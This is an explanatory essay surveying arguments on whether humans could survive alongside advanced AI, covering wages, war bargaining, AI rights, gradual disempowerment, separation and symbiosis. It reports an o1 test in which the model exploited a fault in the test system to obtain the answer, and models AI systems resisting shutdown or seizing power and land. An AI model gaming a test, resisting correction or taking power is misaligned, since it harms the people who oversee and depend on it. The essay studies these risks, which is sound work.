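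The example depends on Alice being short of time, but an AI system can get more done by copying itself. If Alice could run a copy of herself for $100 an hour, the copy would do the return for $50, so Alice would pay Betty no more than that. The most Betty could charge would fall from $500 to $50, even though she is as good an accountant as before.

The same ceiling applies to any job that an AI copy can do. If a copy does a person's daily work for 2, an employer will pay the person at most 2. Someone with savings or a pension might still benefit from working at that wage, but a person who needs 5 a day for food and housing can't live on it. Comparative advantage implies that both sides can gain from trade, but it doesn't guarantee that either gains enough to survive.

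Economists usually apply the principle to trade between countries, and a country that dislikes the terms on offer can rely on its own farms instead. A worker who owns no land doesn't have that option. If people kept enough land and energy to supply one another, they could run their own economy without trading with AI systems. Very low wages are therefore most dangerous when people have also lost those resources, for instance because AI companies have outbid them for land.

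The cost of running a copy of an AI system depends on how scarce computer chips are. Salib and Goldstein draw on the economist Noah Smith, whose essay *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) defends the value of human work. While chips are scarce, every job a copy does displaces another job its chip could have done. Suppose a person's daily work would occupy one chip for a day. If the chip could earn 50 doing something else, an employer would pay a person up to 50. If manufacturers made so many chips that a day's use cost 2, the employer would pay at most 2. As long as chips stay scarce, better AI can even raise human wages, because the chip's other uses become more valuable.

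Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI system that cares only about discovering prime numbers. It could maintain its own servers better than people can, but it hires people to do so and keeps its chips working on primes. In return, it might give them the formula for a vaccine. Trade protects people in this example only if the AI is limited by a resource they can live without, such as chips. If the scarce resource were energy, which people need, the AI would use less of it by doing the maintenance itself. Salib and Goldstein concede that it would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

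### Whether AI could push wages below subsistence

In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, a newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI, Barnett (2025) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could push wages below what workers need to live on. He defines AGI as technology that can replace workers in every kind of task. He accepts that two centuries of automation raised average wages without causing lasting mass unemployment. But AGI in his sense, unlike earlier machines, would leave people no other tasks to move into.

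Adding AGI to an economy is like adding a huge number of workers, which can lower wages. If land and energy don't grow to match, each extra worker adds less output than the one before, and pay falls towards that smaller amount. Better technology pushes wages up by letting each worker produce more, so whether wages fall depends on which effect is larger.

Smith responds to the fear that machines will replace people as cars replaced horses by pointing out that new human tasks seem to have appeared faster than machines have taken over old ones. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws the opposite lesson from horses, which people still keep for entertainment but in far smaller numbers than before the car. Some jobs may likewise survive because customers want a human to do them, as in sport or companionship, but no economic law ensures there will be enough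 of these jobs or that they will pay enough.

In some economic models, wages stay high while people are still needed for essential tasks, then collapse once automation passes a threshold, which can happen before machines do every task. In others, average wages stay above their pre-AGI level because each worker is worth the computing power it would take to replace them. Even then, labour's share of total income can shrink towards zero as the computers' output grows.

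The cost of living could also fall, because machines that do a day's work for 2 would make many goods cheaper. If the cost of a person's needs fell from 5 a day to 1, a wage of 2 would be enough. Land would not get cheaper in this way, and energy might not either. Barnett's outcome is possible, but besides capable AI it requires computing to become abundant while the things people need to survive stay expensive. Forrest Landry's claim that humans would have nothing to exchange goes further, since even working for a wage of 2 is a trade.

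*On comparative advantage and AGI* suggests that people may need income other than wages, which leaves open why those who control the wealth would keep providing it.

### The bargaining model of war

A party that is strong enough may prefer taking resources to trading for them. Political scientists study this choice with the bargaining model of war. Suppose that humans and AI systems dispute resources worth 100. Humans have a 0.4 chance of winning a war, the winner takes everything, and fighting costs each side 10. On average, the two sides can then expect the following from war:

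- Humans get 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30.
- The AI side gets 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50.

Humans do better by settling than by fighting if they get a share above 30. The AI side does better if it gets more than 50, which leaves humans less than 50. Both sides therefore prefer any human share between 30 and 50 to fighting. The range is 20 wide because a settlement saves the combined cost of the war. Game Theory 101's *The Algebraic Bargaining Model of War* explains that such a range exists whatever each side's odds of winning, as long as war is costly.

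Each side's chance of winning a conflict determines how much it gets in a peaceful settlement. If humans had only a 0.01 chance of winning a stake worth 100, and the AI side would lose 1 in the course of winning, it would concede at most 2. Both sides would still prefer peace, but humanity might not survive on those terms.

Wars happen even though some settlement would be better for everyone. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025) applies the usual explanations for this to AGI whose goals conflict with human ones and whose power is roughly comparable to ours. He assumes that both sides act rationally, so the danger doesn't depend on hatred or mistakes in reasoning. It also doesn't require a single AI ruler, because AI systems might pool money and build their own police forces until they resembled a state, or loosely organised systems might fight a guerrilla war inside an existing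 country.

One explanation is that the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose humans put their chance of winning at 0.7 while the AI side puts it at 0.4. Humans will demand at least 60 and the AI side will concede at most 50, so no settlement satisfies both. Given the costs in this example, a deal is impossible when humans rate their chance of winning more than 0.2 higher than the AI side does.

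Goldstein expects large disagreements of this kind. Nobody can convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a probability of victory. There has been no human–AI war to learn from, and the fighting might be over information and networks, with weapons that have no track record. Uncertainty alone doesn't lead to war, because both sides might be equally unsure. But they might analyse the same evidence differently, both would have reason to bluff, and many people might refuse to believe software could defeat them. Better tests of AI capabilities would help with all of these problems, provided both sides believed the results.

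### Why a promise may not be credible

Even if the two sides agree about the odds, peace may fail because the odds will change. Suppose that the human chance of winning will fall from 0.4 to 0.1 as AI improves. The AI side will then expect 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 from a war and will concede at most 20. It can promise humans 40 today, but after the shift it will gain by breaking the promise. Humans who foresee this expect at most 20 later if they keep the peace, but 30 if they fight now. This is a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer a deal to war but at least one can't trust the other to keep it.

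Payment in advance can solve the problem if the future is short, but the longer the future, the less a payment today can make up for humans' later weakness. Suppose that the 100 is a yearly income, that a war now would settle who receives it for good, and that humans' chances of winning drop after the first year. If the income lasts three years, fighting now is worth 110 to humans. The AI side could hand over up to 100 in the first year and would concede up to 30 over the other two, for a total of 130, so the two sides can reach a deal. If the income lasts ten years, fighting now is worth 390 to humans, but a deal could give them at most 200.

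The prospect of a shift in power can prompt an attack meant to prevent it. One of Goldstein's examples is Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. He expects the shift towards AI to be unusually large. Capabilities improve as developers use more data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI systems may speed up the development of their successors. Sudden jumps are the most dangerous because gradual change leaves time to adjust the terms of a bargain.

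Some bargains would shift the balance of power. An AI system that agreed to let people install an off-switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, as would people who agreed to let an AI system improve itself. Compromise doesn't help much, because a limited right to self-improvement still gives the AI a limited gain in power. Goldstein therefore proposes capping the growth of AI capabilities. A cap would make promises easier to believe, but humans and AI systems would have to agree on it while the AI systems stood to gain from refusing.

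A war between humans and AI systems might be hard to limit. Human enemies have often kept to limits that both sides could recognise, such as a coastline or a ban on poison gas. The economist Thomas Schelling called these focal points. They work best when each side has something similar to protect, but an AI side might have no civilians or cities that humans could spare in return for the safety of their own. Its data centres might also be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests creating equivalents, for instance by publishing a "price list" that matches each human city to a cluster of computers, or by giving AI systems their own territory.

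### Rights for AI systems

Goldstein also suggests making peace more valuable by letting AI systems trade, and *AI Rights for Human Safety* develops this idea. Salib and Goldstein start from current law, under which companies own AI systems and may delete or retrain them at will. A company has good reason to replace a system that partly pursues goals of its own, and such a system has good reason to resist. They represent the situation with these payoffs:

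| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

"Attack" covers anything that permanently stops the other side from pursuing its goals, so for humans it includes shutting an AI system down. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side stays peaceful, and 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks. Both therefore attack and end up with 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters for this result.

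Threatening to punish the AI would not help, because it already expects humans to shut it down. Giving it a right not to be deleted could work in Salib and Goldstein's model, but a small change in the payoffs would make this fail. With the original payoffs, humans would exploit the AI without destroying it, giving it 1,500 and keeping 3,500. The AI would obey because rebelling would bring it only 1,000, and humans would keep exploiting it because leaving it alone would bring them only 3,000. If attacking a peaceful opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, however, humans could not give the AI more than 1,000 without keeping less than 3,000 themselves. The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise not to delete it, because humans would give something up every day they kept it.

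Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, which corporations already have. Courts can enforce small bargains, but they could not enforce a contract against starting a war, since the losing side would have no court left to turn to. In a small bargain, an AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. Property rights would stop the AI's owner from confiscating the payment, and the right to sue would stop people from extracting better terms by threatening to damage the AI.

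In the model, each completed trade is worth 3 to each side, while a successful attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker. The two sides can trade repeatedly, but a war ends the relationship. After 1,667 trades, each has gained 5,001, which makes peace more valuable than attack even if neither side is kind.

Salib and Goldstein leave out the tendency to value future gains less than present ones, and say that including it would generally just mean more trades would be needed. This is true only if the tendency is weak. If each trade is worth over 0.06 per cent less than the one before, the total value never reaches 5,000. With one trade a day, that limit is a loss of about 20 per cent of the value each year. A 20 per cent yearly risk that the other side will attack, or will no longer need to trade, has about the same effect as discounting at that rate. Rights therefore work best when both sides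 expect their relationship to last, and a shift in power puts that in doubt.

Even on their own figures, trade doesn't guarantee peace, because if either side expects an attack, its best response is still to attack first. They argue that granting rights would help by signalling that humans intend to cooperate. They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These results support the general mechanism, but they come from trade between humans, who can't copy themselves or become vastly more capable within a few years, as AI systems might.

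Granting AI systems rights could speed up the loss of human power, because an AI with property could buy weapons, political influence or the computing power to improve itself. Salib and Goldstein reply that for AI systems of middling power, war without rights is practically certain, so at worst rights delay it. This reply depends heavily on the prisoner's dilemma being the right model, and they acknowledge that other games are possible. Suppose that humans would lose a war half the time, and that granting rights carried a 30 per cent risk of AI growing too strong to resist. If war without rights had a 90 per cent chance of happening, the risk of defeat would be 45 per cent, and rights would be worth granting. If the chance of war were only 40 per cent, the risk of defeat would be 20 per cent, and granting rights would make things worse.

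To limit this danger, Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems rights to self-improvement, unsupervised copying and general privacy. They leave open whether AI systems should have political rights. They would also impose duties, such as reporting how a system uses computing power. Courts could enforce these duties with fines, because an AI that owns property has something to lose, but only while humans, perhaps with help from other AI systems, remained strong enough to enforce the rulings.

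A much stronger party need not keep its word. Salib and Goldstein accept this, but argue that an AI would have to be extremely powerful before it could win a war with almost no losses and had nothing to gain from trade. The wage example suggests that the gains from trade could run out sooner than they expect. If a person lives on resources that an AI could use to earn 5 a day, and sells the AI work worth 2 a day, the AI would gain 3 a day by taking the resources. Only the cost of taking them would then protect the person. A reader commenting on *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, Goldstein's online summary of his paper, goes further and compares a far superior AI to a hurricane, with which nobody can negotiate. Goldstein says the model does not apply to AI systems dramatically stronger than humans, just as it does not apply to people stepping on anthills.

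### Losing influence without a conflict

Humans might also lose their position even if both sides keep every agreement. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that even incremental AI development could erode human influence over the main systems of society, to the point of an existential catastrophe. The argument does not depend on AI being hostile. Earlier researchers had studied AI's possible effects on systems such as the economy in isolation.

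Institutions serve people partly because they depend on people's taxes and work. A government that relies on income tax has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated, and a company that needs workers has a reason to treat them tolerably. If the government could rely on taxes from data centres and the company on the work of AI systems, both would lose some of that reason. People's interests could then count for less even if no official or manager wanted to harm anyone.

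People could get richer while their share of total income falls. Suppose they begin with an income of 90, and AI systems, or the firms that run them, begin with 10. If human income grows by 2 per cent a year and AI income by 20 per cent, after twenty years human income will be about 134 and AI income about 383. The human share will have fallen from 90 per cent to 26 per cent, although neither side has taken anything from the other. When both sides bid for land or pay for political campaigns, the share may matter more than the amount. Property rights for AI systems could speed up the fall in the human share even if they prevented a war.

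*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one way a gradual loss of control could threaten people's survival. As AI comes into wide use, people lose their jobs and eventually can't afford basic necessities. Because the harm results from many separate decisions, there may be no single system to switch off. The paper concludes that much of the protection would have to come from managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

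*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while humans slowly lose power. This assumption may be wrong, because people who lose their income can vote for restrictions, strike or riot, and a slow decline gives them more time to do so than a sudden attack. But if each year brings cheaper goods and better medicine, voters may see no reason to object until they have lost much of their influence.

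Another reply is that people can keep their influence without working. Pensioners own property, vote and receive a large share of public spending in many countries. Their position is secure partly because younger people still run the institutions that protect them and expect to grow old themselves. AI systems would have no such expectation, so people would have to rely on the systems' alignment instead. That includes the systems that advise governments and manage companies as well as those that talk to the public.

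Kulveit and colleagues don't think the outcome is inevitable. They call for slowing the growth of AI's influence where necessary, strengthening human influence, and coordinating internationally. A country acting alone would have less incentive to do this, because its companies and armed forces could fall behind those of countries that handed more decisions to AI.

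## Separation into different territories or environments

People who couldn't outcompete AI systems and had nothing to sell them might still be safe if the two were separated, though any such arrangement lasts only as long as someone maintains it. AI systems could move to space, or a physical barrier could keep them away from people. The two sides could also respect each other's property, or governments could stop anyone from building such systems.

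| Kind of separation | Who maintains it | What happens if they stop |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | The AI systems, by staying away | They come back, or their work in space affects Earth |
| Physical barrier | Whoever builds and repairs it | Machines, heat or poisons get through |
| Property rights | Whoever is strong enough to enforce them | The stronger side can take the weaker side's land |
| Ban on building the systems | Every state and company able to build them | One defector can end the separation for everyone |

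### Distance

If AI systems moved into space, people would not need walls or police to stay separate from them, but would also have no way to stop them from returning.

An AI system could also damage Earth after leaving it. The Sun is eight light-minutes away and, as *On Eating the Sun* points out, contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years. The physical limits on a computer's speed and memory rise with its energy, nearly all of which is in its mass. An AI that wanted more computing power would therefore have reason to use the Sun before travelling to the next star, 4.25 light-years away. If it collected all the Sun's light, Earth would go dark even if no machines landed there. Humans and the AI would have almost no contact, but the effect on people would be too great to call this separation.

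People can also build another AI after one leaves. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, imagines an AI that escapes into the woods with a small solar panel and bothers nobody. He argues that its developer would call that a failure and build a replacement. Developers want systems that do useful work, so if an AI left for the asteroid belt, they would probably keep building replacements until one stayed.

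### Property rights and Tegmark's zones

In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) describes a libertarian utopia in which the Earth is divided into three kinds of zone. Robots run the machine zones, which consist of factories and computing centres with no biological life. Humans, robots, cyborgs and uploads live side by side in the mixed zones. The human-only zones ban enhanced organisms and any machine with general intelligence at or above the human level. They exist because groups of humans agreed early on never to sell property there to non-humans.

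Residents of the human-only zones are better off than most people today. They produce goods for one another, so it does them little harm that the machines don't want what they make. In the mixed zones, land is the only human property the machines want to buy. Most landowners there have sold a small part of theirs in return for a guaranteed income for themselves and their descendants.

The superintelligent AIs uphold these property rights under an agreement among themselves to protect private property, including that of humans. If they changed their minds, nobody else would be strong enough to stop them. Tegmark doubts that they would keep the agreement, since they don't need humans for anything. The futurist Ray Kurzweil expects AIs to respect humans for having created them. Tegmark replies that our genes created us, yet we thwart their "goals" whenever we use birth control.

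Self-interest is a better reason to expect AIs to respect human property. A rule that protects everyone's property also protects each AI from the others, and an exception for humans might weaken it. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of Yudkowsky's essay *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, one reader argues along these lines that AIs could grow rich within existing law. Another replies that superintelligences should find it easy to coordinate on a new system that leaves humans out. History supports the reply to some extent, since European settlers in America enforced property rights among themselves while taking land from the people who already lived there.

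People could also lose their land legally. Tegmark suggests that AIs could use persuasion to get people to sell, or to campaign for lifting the ban on sales. Even a committed opponent of technology might sell a field to save a sick child. If each generation sold only 5 per cent of the land it inherited, people would have about a fifth of it left after thirty generations, and they could hardly buy it back if AIs had bid up the price. Another LessWrong commenter doubts that consent would mean much across such a gap in ability, and asks how anyone could confirm that a dog had agreed to a sale without being cheated.

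### A ban on building superintelligence

A ban keeps people apart from superintelligence by ensuring that it never exists. In Tegmark's Gatekeeper scenario, a superintelligence enforces the ban.

The Gatekeeper would begin by spreading ideas in favour of human self-determination. If researchers still tried to build another superintelligence, it would discourage them, then distract them, and finally sabotage their work, perhaps by erasing their memories of it. This ban would not depend on human cooperation. But the Gatekeeper's designers would have to give it exactly the right goal and make sure it kept that goal while improving itself, so they would already have solved much of the alignment problem. Any mistake would be hard to undo. The Gatekeeper would also do nothing to stop people from causing great suffering or driving themselves extinct by other means.

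A ban run by humans needs the cooperation of everyone able to build the technology. Yudkowsky argues that if OpenAI stopped, Meta or a dozen start-ups would carry on, so he wants an international treaty that shuts down the development of superintelligence everywhere. Suppose twenty states could build it and each has a 99 per cent chance of complying through each decade. If they act independently, the chance that all of them comply is about 82 per cent for one decade and 37 per cent for five. But a violation need not be fatal, because building a superintelligence would take time and inspectors could still stop the project if they found it before it was finished.

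### Landry's argument against a lasting barrier

In *No People as Pets*, the researcher and philosopher Forrest Landry argues that AGI would eventually destroy all carbon-based life. By AGI he means a machine that can expand itself and has no limits on the decisions it makes. He reasons as follows:

1. An AI always runs on hardware, so it has to look after its hardware.
2. Making and maintaining hardware takes conditions that harm carbon-based life.
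3. Carbon-based life can therefore survive only if a barrier separates it from the machines.
4. Only the AI could maintain this barrier.
5. The barrier must never fail, because a single gap would be fatal.
6. The AI would maintain the barrier only in exchange for something it valued.
7. Humans could offer only physical, intellectual or reproductive labour, and the AI would want none of these.

It follows that the AI would have no reason to maintain the barrier, or even to keep humans as pets.

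The claim about hardware is the easiest to accept. Software can't run without a machine, and an AI with almost any long-term goal would have reason to keep its machines working, though a system that completes one task and stops would have less reason to do so.

### Whether chips and people need separate environments

The claim about harmful conditions rests on chemistry. Landry's side says that carbon reactions generally occur between −100 and 500 °C and silicon reactions between 500 and 3,000 °C. Machines also use a wider range of elements and would do better without oxygen, which causes rust. Living things can't break down what machines leave behind, so any material the machines take is lost to the natural cycle.

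Parts of chip manufacturing fit this description. Silicon melts at about 1,414 °C, and factories use poisonous gases such as arsine. But furnaces and sealed pipes contain these hazards, and people work a few metres away at around 20 °C. Chip makers also need oxygen to grow insulating layers on heated silicon, and large amounts of very pure water to rinse the wafers. Finished chips work best when cool, as Landry's side accepts, and technicians can walk through a running data centre without protective suits. Silicon compounds are not generally toxic to life. Most sand is silica, and algae called diatoms build their shells from it.

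At present, then, the walls of furnaces and gas cabinets are barrier enough, and people and machines can share a city. Landry's conclusion requires the machine economy to grow until no such walls could contain its effects. *How ‘Human-Human’ dynamics give way to ‘Human-AI’ and then ‘AI-AI’ dynamics*, an outline of his position, predicts this growth, claiming that once AI systems no longer depend on trade with people, they will reshape the environment to preserve their hardware and add more of it at an ever faster rate. The outline mostly asserts this without demonstrating it.

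Growth on that scale would be dangerous even without exotic chemistry. The world uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, while Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use grew by 2.3 per cent a year, it would match the absorbed sunlight in a little under 400 years. If the energy came from nuclear power or from collectors in space, all of it would end up as extra heat, and the planet would become too hot for people long before then. This is consistent with Landry's statement in a 2023 interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 183*, that the harm might not appear for hundreds of years. But the calculation assumes, rather than shows, that nothing would limit growth.

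Landry gives two reasons for thinking that only the AI could maintain the barrier. The first is that silicon-based materials are harder and can withstand conditions that living tissue can't. This doesn't rule out a barrier maintained by people, who already use steel and concrete to contain nuclear reactors. The second is that an AI with far more energy could break through anything people built. This is plausible if the AI is vastly stronger, but it doesn't depend on what the AI or people are made of.

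### Whether one breach would be fatal

Landry thinks a single pinhole in the barrier would end the separation, because an AI "species" that got through would multiply like a virus and consume everything on the other side. Any barrier with a constant risk of failure would eventually fail. At a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, it would have about a 50 per cent chance of lasting 700 years and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years.

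This assumes that nobody can repair a breach. But intruding machines would need chips, power and factories, and defenders could find and destroy the machines while they were building these. People have removed invasive species even after they spread widely, such as the rats on the island of South Georgia. A breach would be irreparable only if the intruders multiplied faster than the defenders could respond. Tiny machines that copied themselves from common materials might do this, but Landry's general points about silicon don't show that such machines are possible. The defenders could also include the AI that maintained the barrier, if its goal was still to protect people.

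The risk may not be constant either. If it keeps falling fast enough, even an imperfect barrier could have a good chance of lasting forever. For example, if the risk began at 0.1 per cent a year and halved every century as the builders learned from near misses, the barrier would have about an 87 per cent chance of never failing.

Jim Rutt, the interviewer, pointed out that engineers can't guarantee a bridge will never fall, but they can make it safe enough to use. Landry answered that engineers have equations that predict how a bridge will behave in a storm, while nobody has anything comparable for advanced AI. He relied on Rice's theorem, a result in computer science implying that no single procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a given way. He concluded that we can't even estimate how likely an AI is to stay aligned for ten minutes.

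The theorem doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Engineers can prove things about particular programs if they write those programs in a form that people can check. Landry's side replies that an AI with no limits on its decisions would not confine itself to such programs. That is true by definition, but a commenter on a summary of Landry's argument points out that nobody has to build an AI without limits. Landry's argument is stronger for current methods, since developers train large models without being able to prove how they will behave.

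Rutt also proposed sending a system a million test questions and studying the results. Landry thought this would work only while the inputs stayed similar. People publish what a chatbot writes, developers train the next model on it, and in time the system faces conditions the tests never covered. This is a good reason to keep testing, and the tests can still be informative.

### Whether the AI would need payment

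The claim that humans would have nothing to offer is plausible in the long run, at least for labour. Machines already move heavier loads than people can and process many kinds of information faster. But people still do the work of producing new machines, because they run the factories that make chips and the companies that design them. Landry expects this to end once machines can do all of that work themselves. Comparative advantage might preserve some trade even then, though perhaps at wages too low to live on.

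His list also leaves out property. In Tegmark's mixed zones, people who do no work live on the income from land they sold. That income protects them only while the AIs recognise their ownership, but the same is true of payment for labour.

The claim that the AI would maintain the barrier only in return for something is more doubtful. People fence nature reserves and pay wardens to guard them, although the animals offer no labour in exchange. The commenter who questioned Landry's definition of AGI objects that his argument assumes an AI with no built-in care for people. How developers can make an AI care about people is the ordinary alignment problem, and Landry would have to show that nobody can solve it to show that the barrier must fail.

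Landry answers that alignment depends on how each side gets and uses energy, so humans and machines will come to pursue different goals because their physical needs are so different. He adds that no method of control could prevent this. His supporters also argue that an AI that constantly rewrites its own code would eventually change or get round any instruction to protect people.

But an AI that can remove a goal still needs a reason to do so. An AI that cared about people would judge a proposed change partly by its effect on them, much as most parents would refuse a drug that made them indifferent to their children. Accidental changes are a more serious problem. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *The Control Problem*, one of Landry's supporters recalls a physicist who insisted that very good error-correcting code would deal with them. The supporter replies that such suggestions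 overlook what error correction involves in practice. A computer can repair a damaged file by comparing it with an intact copy, but there is no equivalent reference for checking whether an AI's effects on the world are safe for people.

Competition could also weaken an AI population's care for humans, as in Hendrycks's argument, because AIs that didn't devote resources to the barrier could outgrow those that did. Landry's argument therefore applies more strongly to many competing AIs than to a single AI, or to a group that could make all its members contribute. In both cases, he shows only that care would need continual protection, not that it must disappear.

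### The cost of sparing Earth

An AI that left people alone without needing payment would still give up resources it could have used. Some opponents of restrictions on AI argue that this loss would be so small that a superintelligence would have no reason to take Earth's resources. Yudkowsky argued against this in his 2024 essay.

He supposes that a superintelligence surrounds the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), and asks how much sunlight it would lose by leaving a gap for Earth. Earth has a radius of about 6.4 million metres and lies 150 billion metres from the Sun, so it intercepts about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light. The same share of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion would be about $77. Arnault won't send $77 to a stranger merely because he can afford it. Likewise, leaving the gap would make a superintelligence slightly worse off, so it would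 leave one only if it wanted something the gap provided.

Yudkowsky claims only that the size of the solar system is no substitute for AIs caring about humans. He doesn't claim that Arnault never gives money away, and the essay leaves the case against AIs caring about humans to other arguments. If a superintelligence did care, it wouldn't need a large solar system to keep us alive. A human body uses about 100 watts, so humanity needs about 800 gigawatts, which is roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Farming captures sunlight inefficiently, so the real requirement is much higher, but his point still holds.

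Leaving a gap would not be enough, however. As a LessWrong commenter notes, the collectors would give off the energy they used as infrared radiation, which would bring about as much energy to Earth as sunlight does now. This would roughly double the energy Earth absorbs and make it around 50 °C hotter. The AI would have to add a shield or direct the waste heat elsewhere. It would also have to do without Earth's materials, and any delay could mean losing distant stars, because the expansion of the universe is carrying them out of reach. Sparing Earth would therefore require giving up more than the $77 comparison implies, though still little compared with the resources of the whole solar system. For a new superintelligence that had not yet built anything in space, leaving Earth to humans might mean giving up most of what it had.

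An AI might also stop expanding once it had enough, and then the light would have no further value to it. Yudkowsky thinks this is unlikely because developers train AI to solve hard problems, which rewards persistence. He cites a 2024 test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a program that failed to start. The model searched the network, found a fault in the test system, and used it to start a new copy of the program that output the answer. He also mentions the chess program Stockfish, which competes for every pawn although nobody built in a desire for pawns.

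A commenter offers HexHex, a program that plays the board game Hex, as a counterexample. Its developers rewarded it for winning but not for winning quickly, so it often takes a slow route in games it is sure to win. Persistence therefore depends on what the training rewards. But Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence might end up with a hundred different desires, and just one that more energy could always satisfy a little better would be enough for it to keep seeking more. Even an AI content with little might build a more ambitious one to do its work. HexHex shows that a system with one narrow goal can be restrained, but this is weak evidence about a system with many goals.

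### Weak preferences in favour of humans

Since sparing Earth would take so few resources, a superintelligence might do it even if it cared only slightly about keeping humans alive. Commenters attribute this view to the AI researcher Paul Christiano and say that Carl Shulman largely agrees. If a superintelligence were willing to devote a billionth of the solar system's resources to human survival, that would be twice what the gap in the collectors requires. A trillionth would not be enough, unless the AI also controlled resources far beyond the solar system.

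Arnault's own record supports both sides. One commenter estimates that he has given about $100 million to charity, over a million times the $77 in the comparison. But he chose the causes, and a generous superintelligence might likewise choose to help something other than humans. Another reader suggests an analogy in which Arnault takes over a company that earns its founder $77 a year and turns it into a fortune. The founder then asks to keep the $77 a year as a pension. Many people would agree, because he wants only to keep what he already had. Humans are in a similar position. They already exist, so a superintelligence must decide what happens to them, whereas it might never consider most other uses for its resources. This makes humans more likely to get its attention, but does not give it a reason to be kind to them.

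An AI that cares a little about people might still not care enough to keep them alive. If machines were taking Earth apart for materials, air and food would no longer be free, and people would need expensive artificial habitats. An AI willing to spend only a dollar on each person would let them die. It might also care about the wrong thing, such as keeping people in a permanent state of pleasure. One commenter asks why an AI with a faint wish to protect weaker beings wouldn't have an equally faint wish to exercise power over them, and says they would rather die than find out. The possibility that an AI cares a little therefore makes human survival more likely than Yudkowsky's comparison suggests, but it doesn't make it likely that people would live as they chose.

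Van Belle lists several reasons why a superintelligence might have some regard for humans. It might treat them well in the hope that its own, more powerful successors would treat it well. It might preserve them as insurance, in case they have qualities it can't reproduce. It might also give them the benefit of the doubt about whether they can suffer, as British law now does for lobsters and octopuses. Van Belle acknowledges that no empirical evidence supports any of these principles, and expects a superintelligence to put its own needs first.

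Some LessWrong commenters add that a superintelligence might suspect it was in a simulation testing how it treats its creators, or that it might one day meet an alien superintelligence that would judge it on the same basis. If failing the test meant losing everything, sparing Earth's sunlight would be worthwhile even if the chance of such a test were only about 1 in 2 billion. But a judge might instead reward an AI for using every resource efficiently. The argument works only if the AI thinks a judge who rewards mercy is more likely than one who rewards efficiency, by at least 1 in 2 billion, and neither we nor the AI would have much evidence about which is more likely.

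## Symbiosis, from mutual benefit to dependence

An AI that couldn't function without people would have a reason to keep them alive even if it didn't care about them. Mutual dependence therefore seems to protect people better than a barrier or a weak preference for mercy would. Many such partnerships exist in nature, and in a few of them the partners have become a single organism. These partnerships can last more than a billion years, but one partner may lose almost all of its independence.

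### How a bacterium became part of a cell

Mitochondria, the parts of our cells that use oxygen to release energy from food, descend from a free-living bacterium. According to *Mitochondria and Epigenetic Regulation*, another microbe engulfed this bacterium about 1.8 to 2 billion years ago but did not digest it. Nobody can observe the stages by which it became a mitochondrion, and biologists disagree about their order, but the change had four main parts.

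At first, the host repeatedly gained energy from the bacterium, which gained shelter and food in return, though either could probably still have lived alone. They became dependent on each other as each lost abilities that the other supplied. A cell that loses a gene it no longer needs also no longer uses energy to copy it, so such losses tend to accumulate, and they are hard to reverse.

The partners' reproductive success also became linked. A bacterium that can move to a new host may gain by exploiting its current one, but a bacterium that passes only from a host cell to that cell's offspring dies if it kills its host. Some conflict remains, because a mitochondrion that copies itself faster than its neighbours can spread within a cell even if it produces less energy.

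Finally, the bacterium lost its independent life. Many of its genes disappeared or moved into the host's own genome. Human mitochondria now carry instructions for only 13 proteins, and genes in the cell's nucleus encode more than a thousand others that they need. *Translating Research on Evolutionary Transitions Into the Teaching of Hierarchical Complexity* explains that this loss and transfer of genes was necessary to prevent cheating. The partnership is stable partly because the bacterium can no longer act against its host.

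### Domesticated animals

Cattle descend from the aurochs, a wild ox that died out in 1627. There are now about 1.5 billion cattle, so domestication was a great success for the aurochs if we measure success by the number of descendants. But it is much harder to call the relationship mutualism if we measure by freedom or welfare, since farmers control the lives of cattle at least as fully as owners control those of pet dogs.

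Domestication can also make dependence one-sided. Breeders have given commercial turkeys such large breasts that most can no longer mate naturally, so farmers inseminate them artificially. These turkeys would die out without people, who could manage without them. A cell, by contrast, needs its mitochondria as much as they need the cell. A partner is safe only if the other side depends on it, and its own dependence gives it no protection.

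A growing human population would therefore be weak evidence of a good relationship with AI. An AI could provide food and medicine for 20 billion people while deciding where they lived and whether they had children. If it kept them for a purpose that machines could later serve better, their numbers might fall, as those of horses did once people had cars.

### What humans and AI would have to inherit together

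In biology, an evolutionary transition in individuality is the formation of a new kind of organism from older ones. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) argues that humans and AI could undergo one. Rainey, an evolutionary biologist, distinguishes between fraternal transitions, which join related units such as the cells of a body, and egalitarian transitions, which join unlike partners such as a host cell and its bacterium. The partners in an egalitarian transition need not have equal power.

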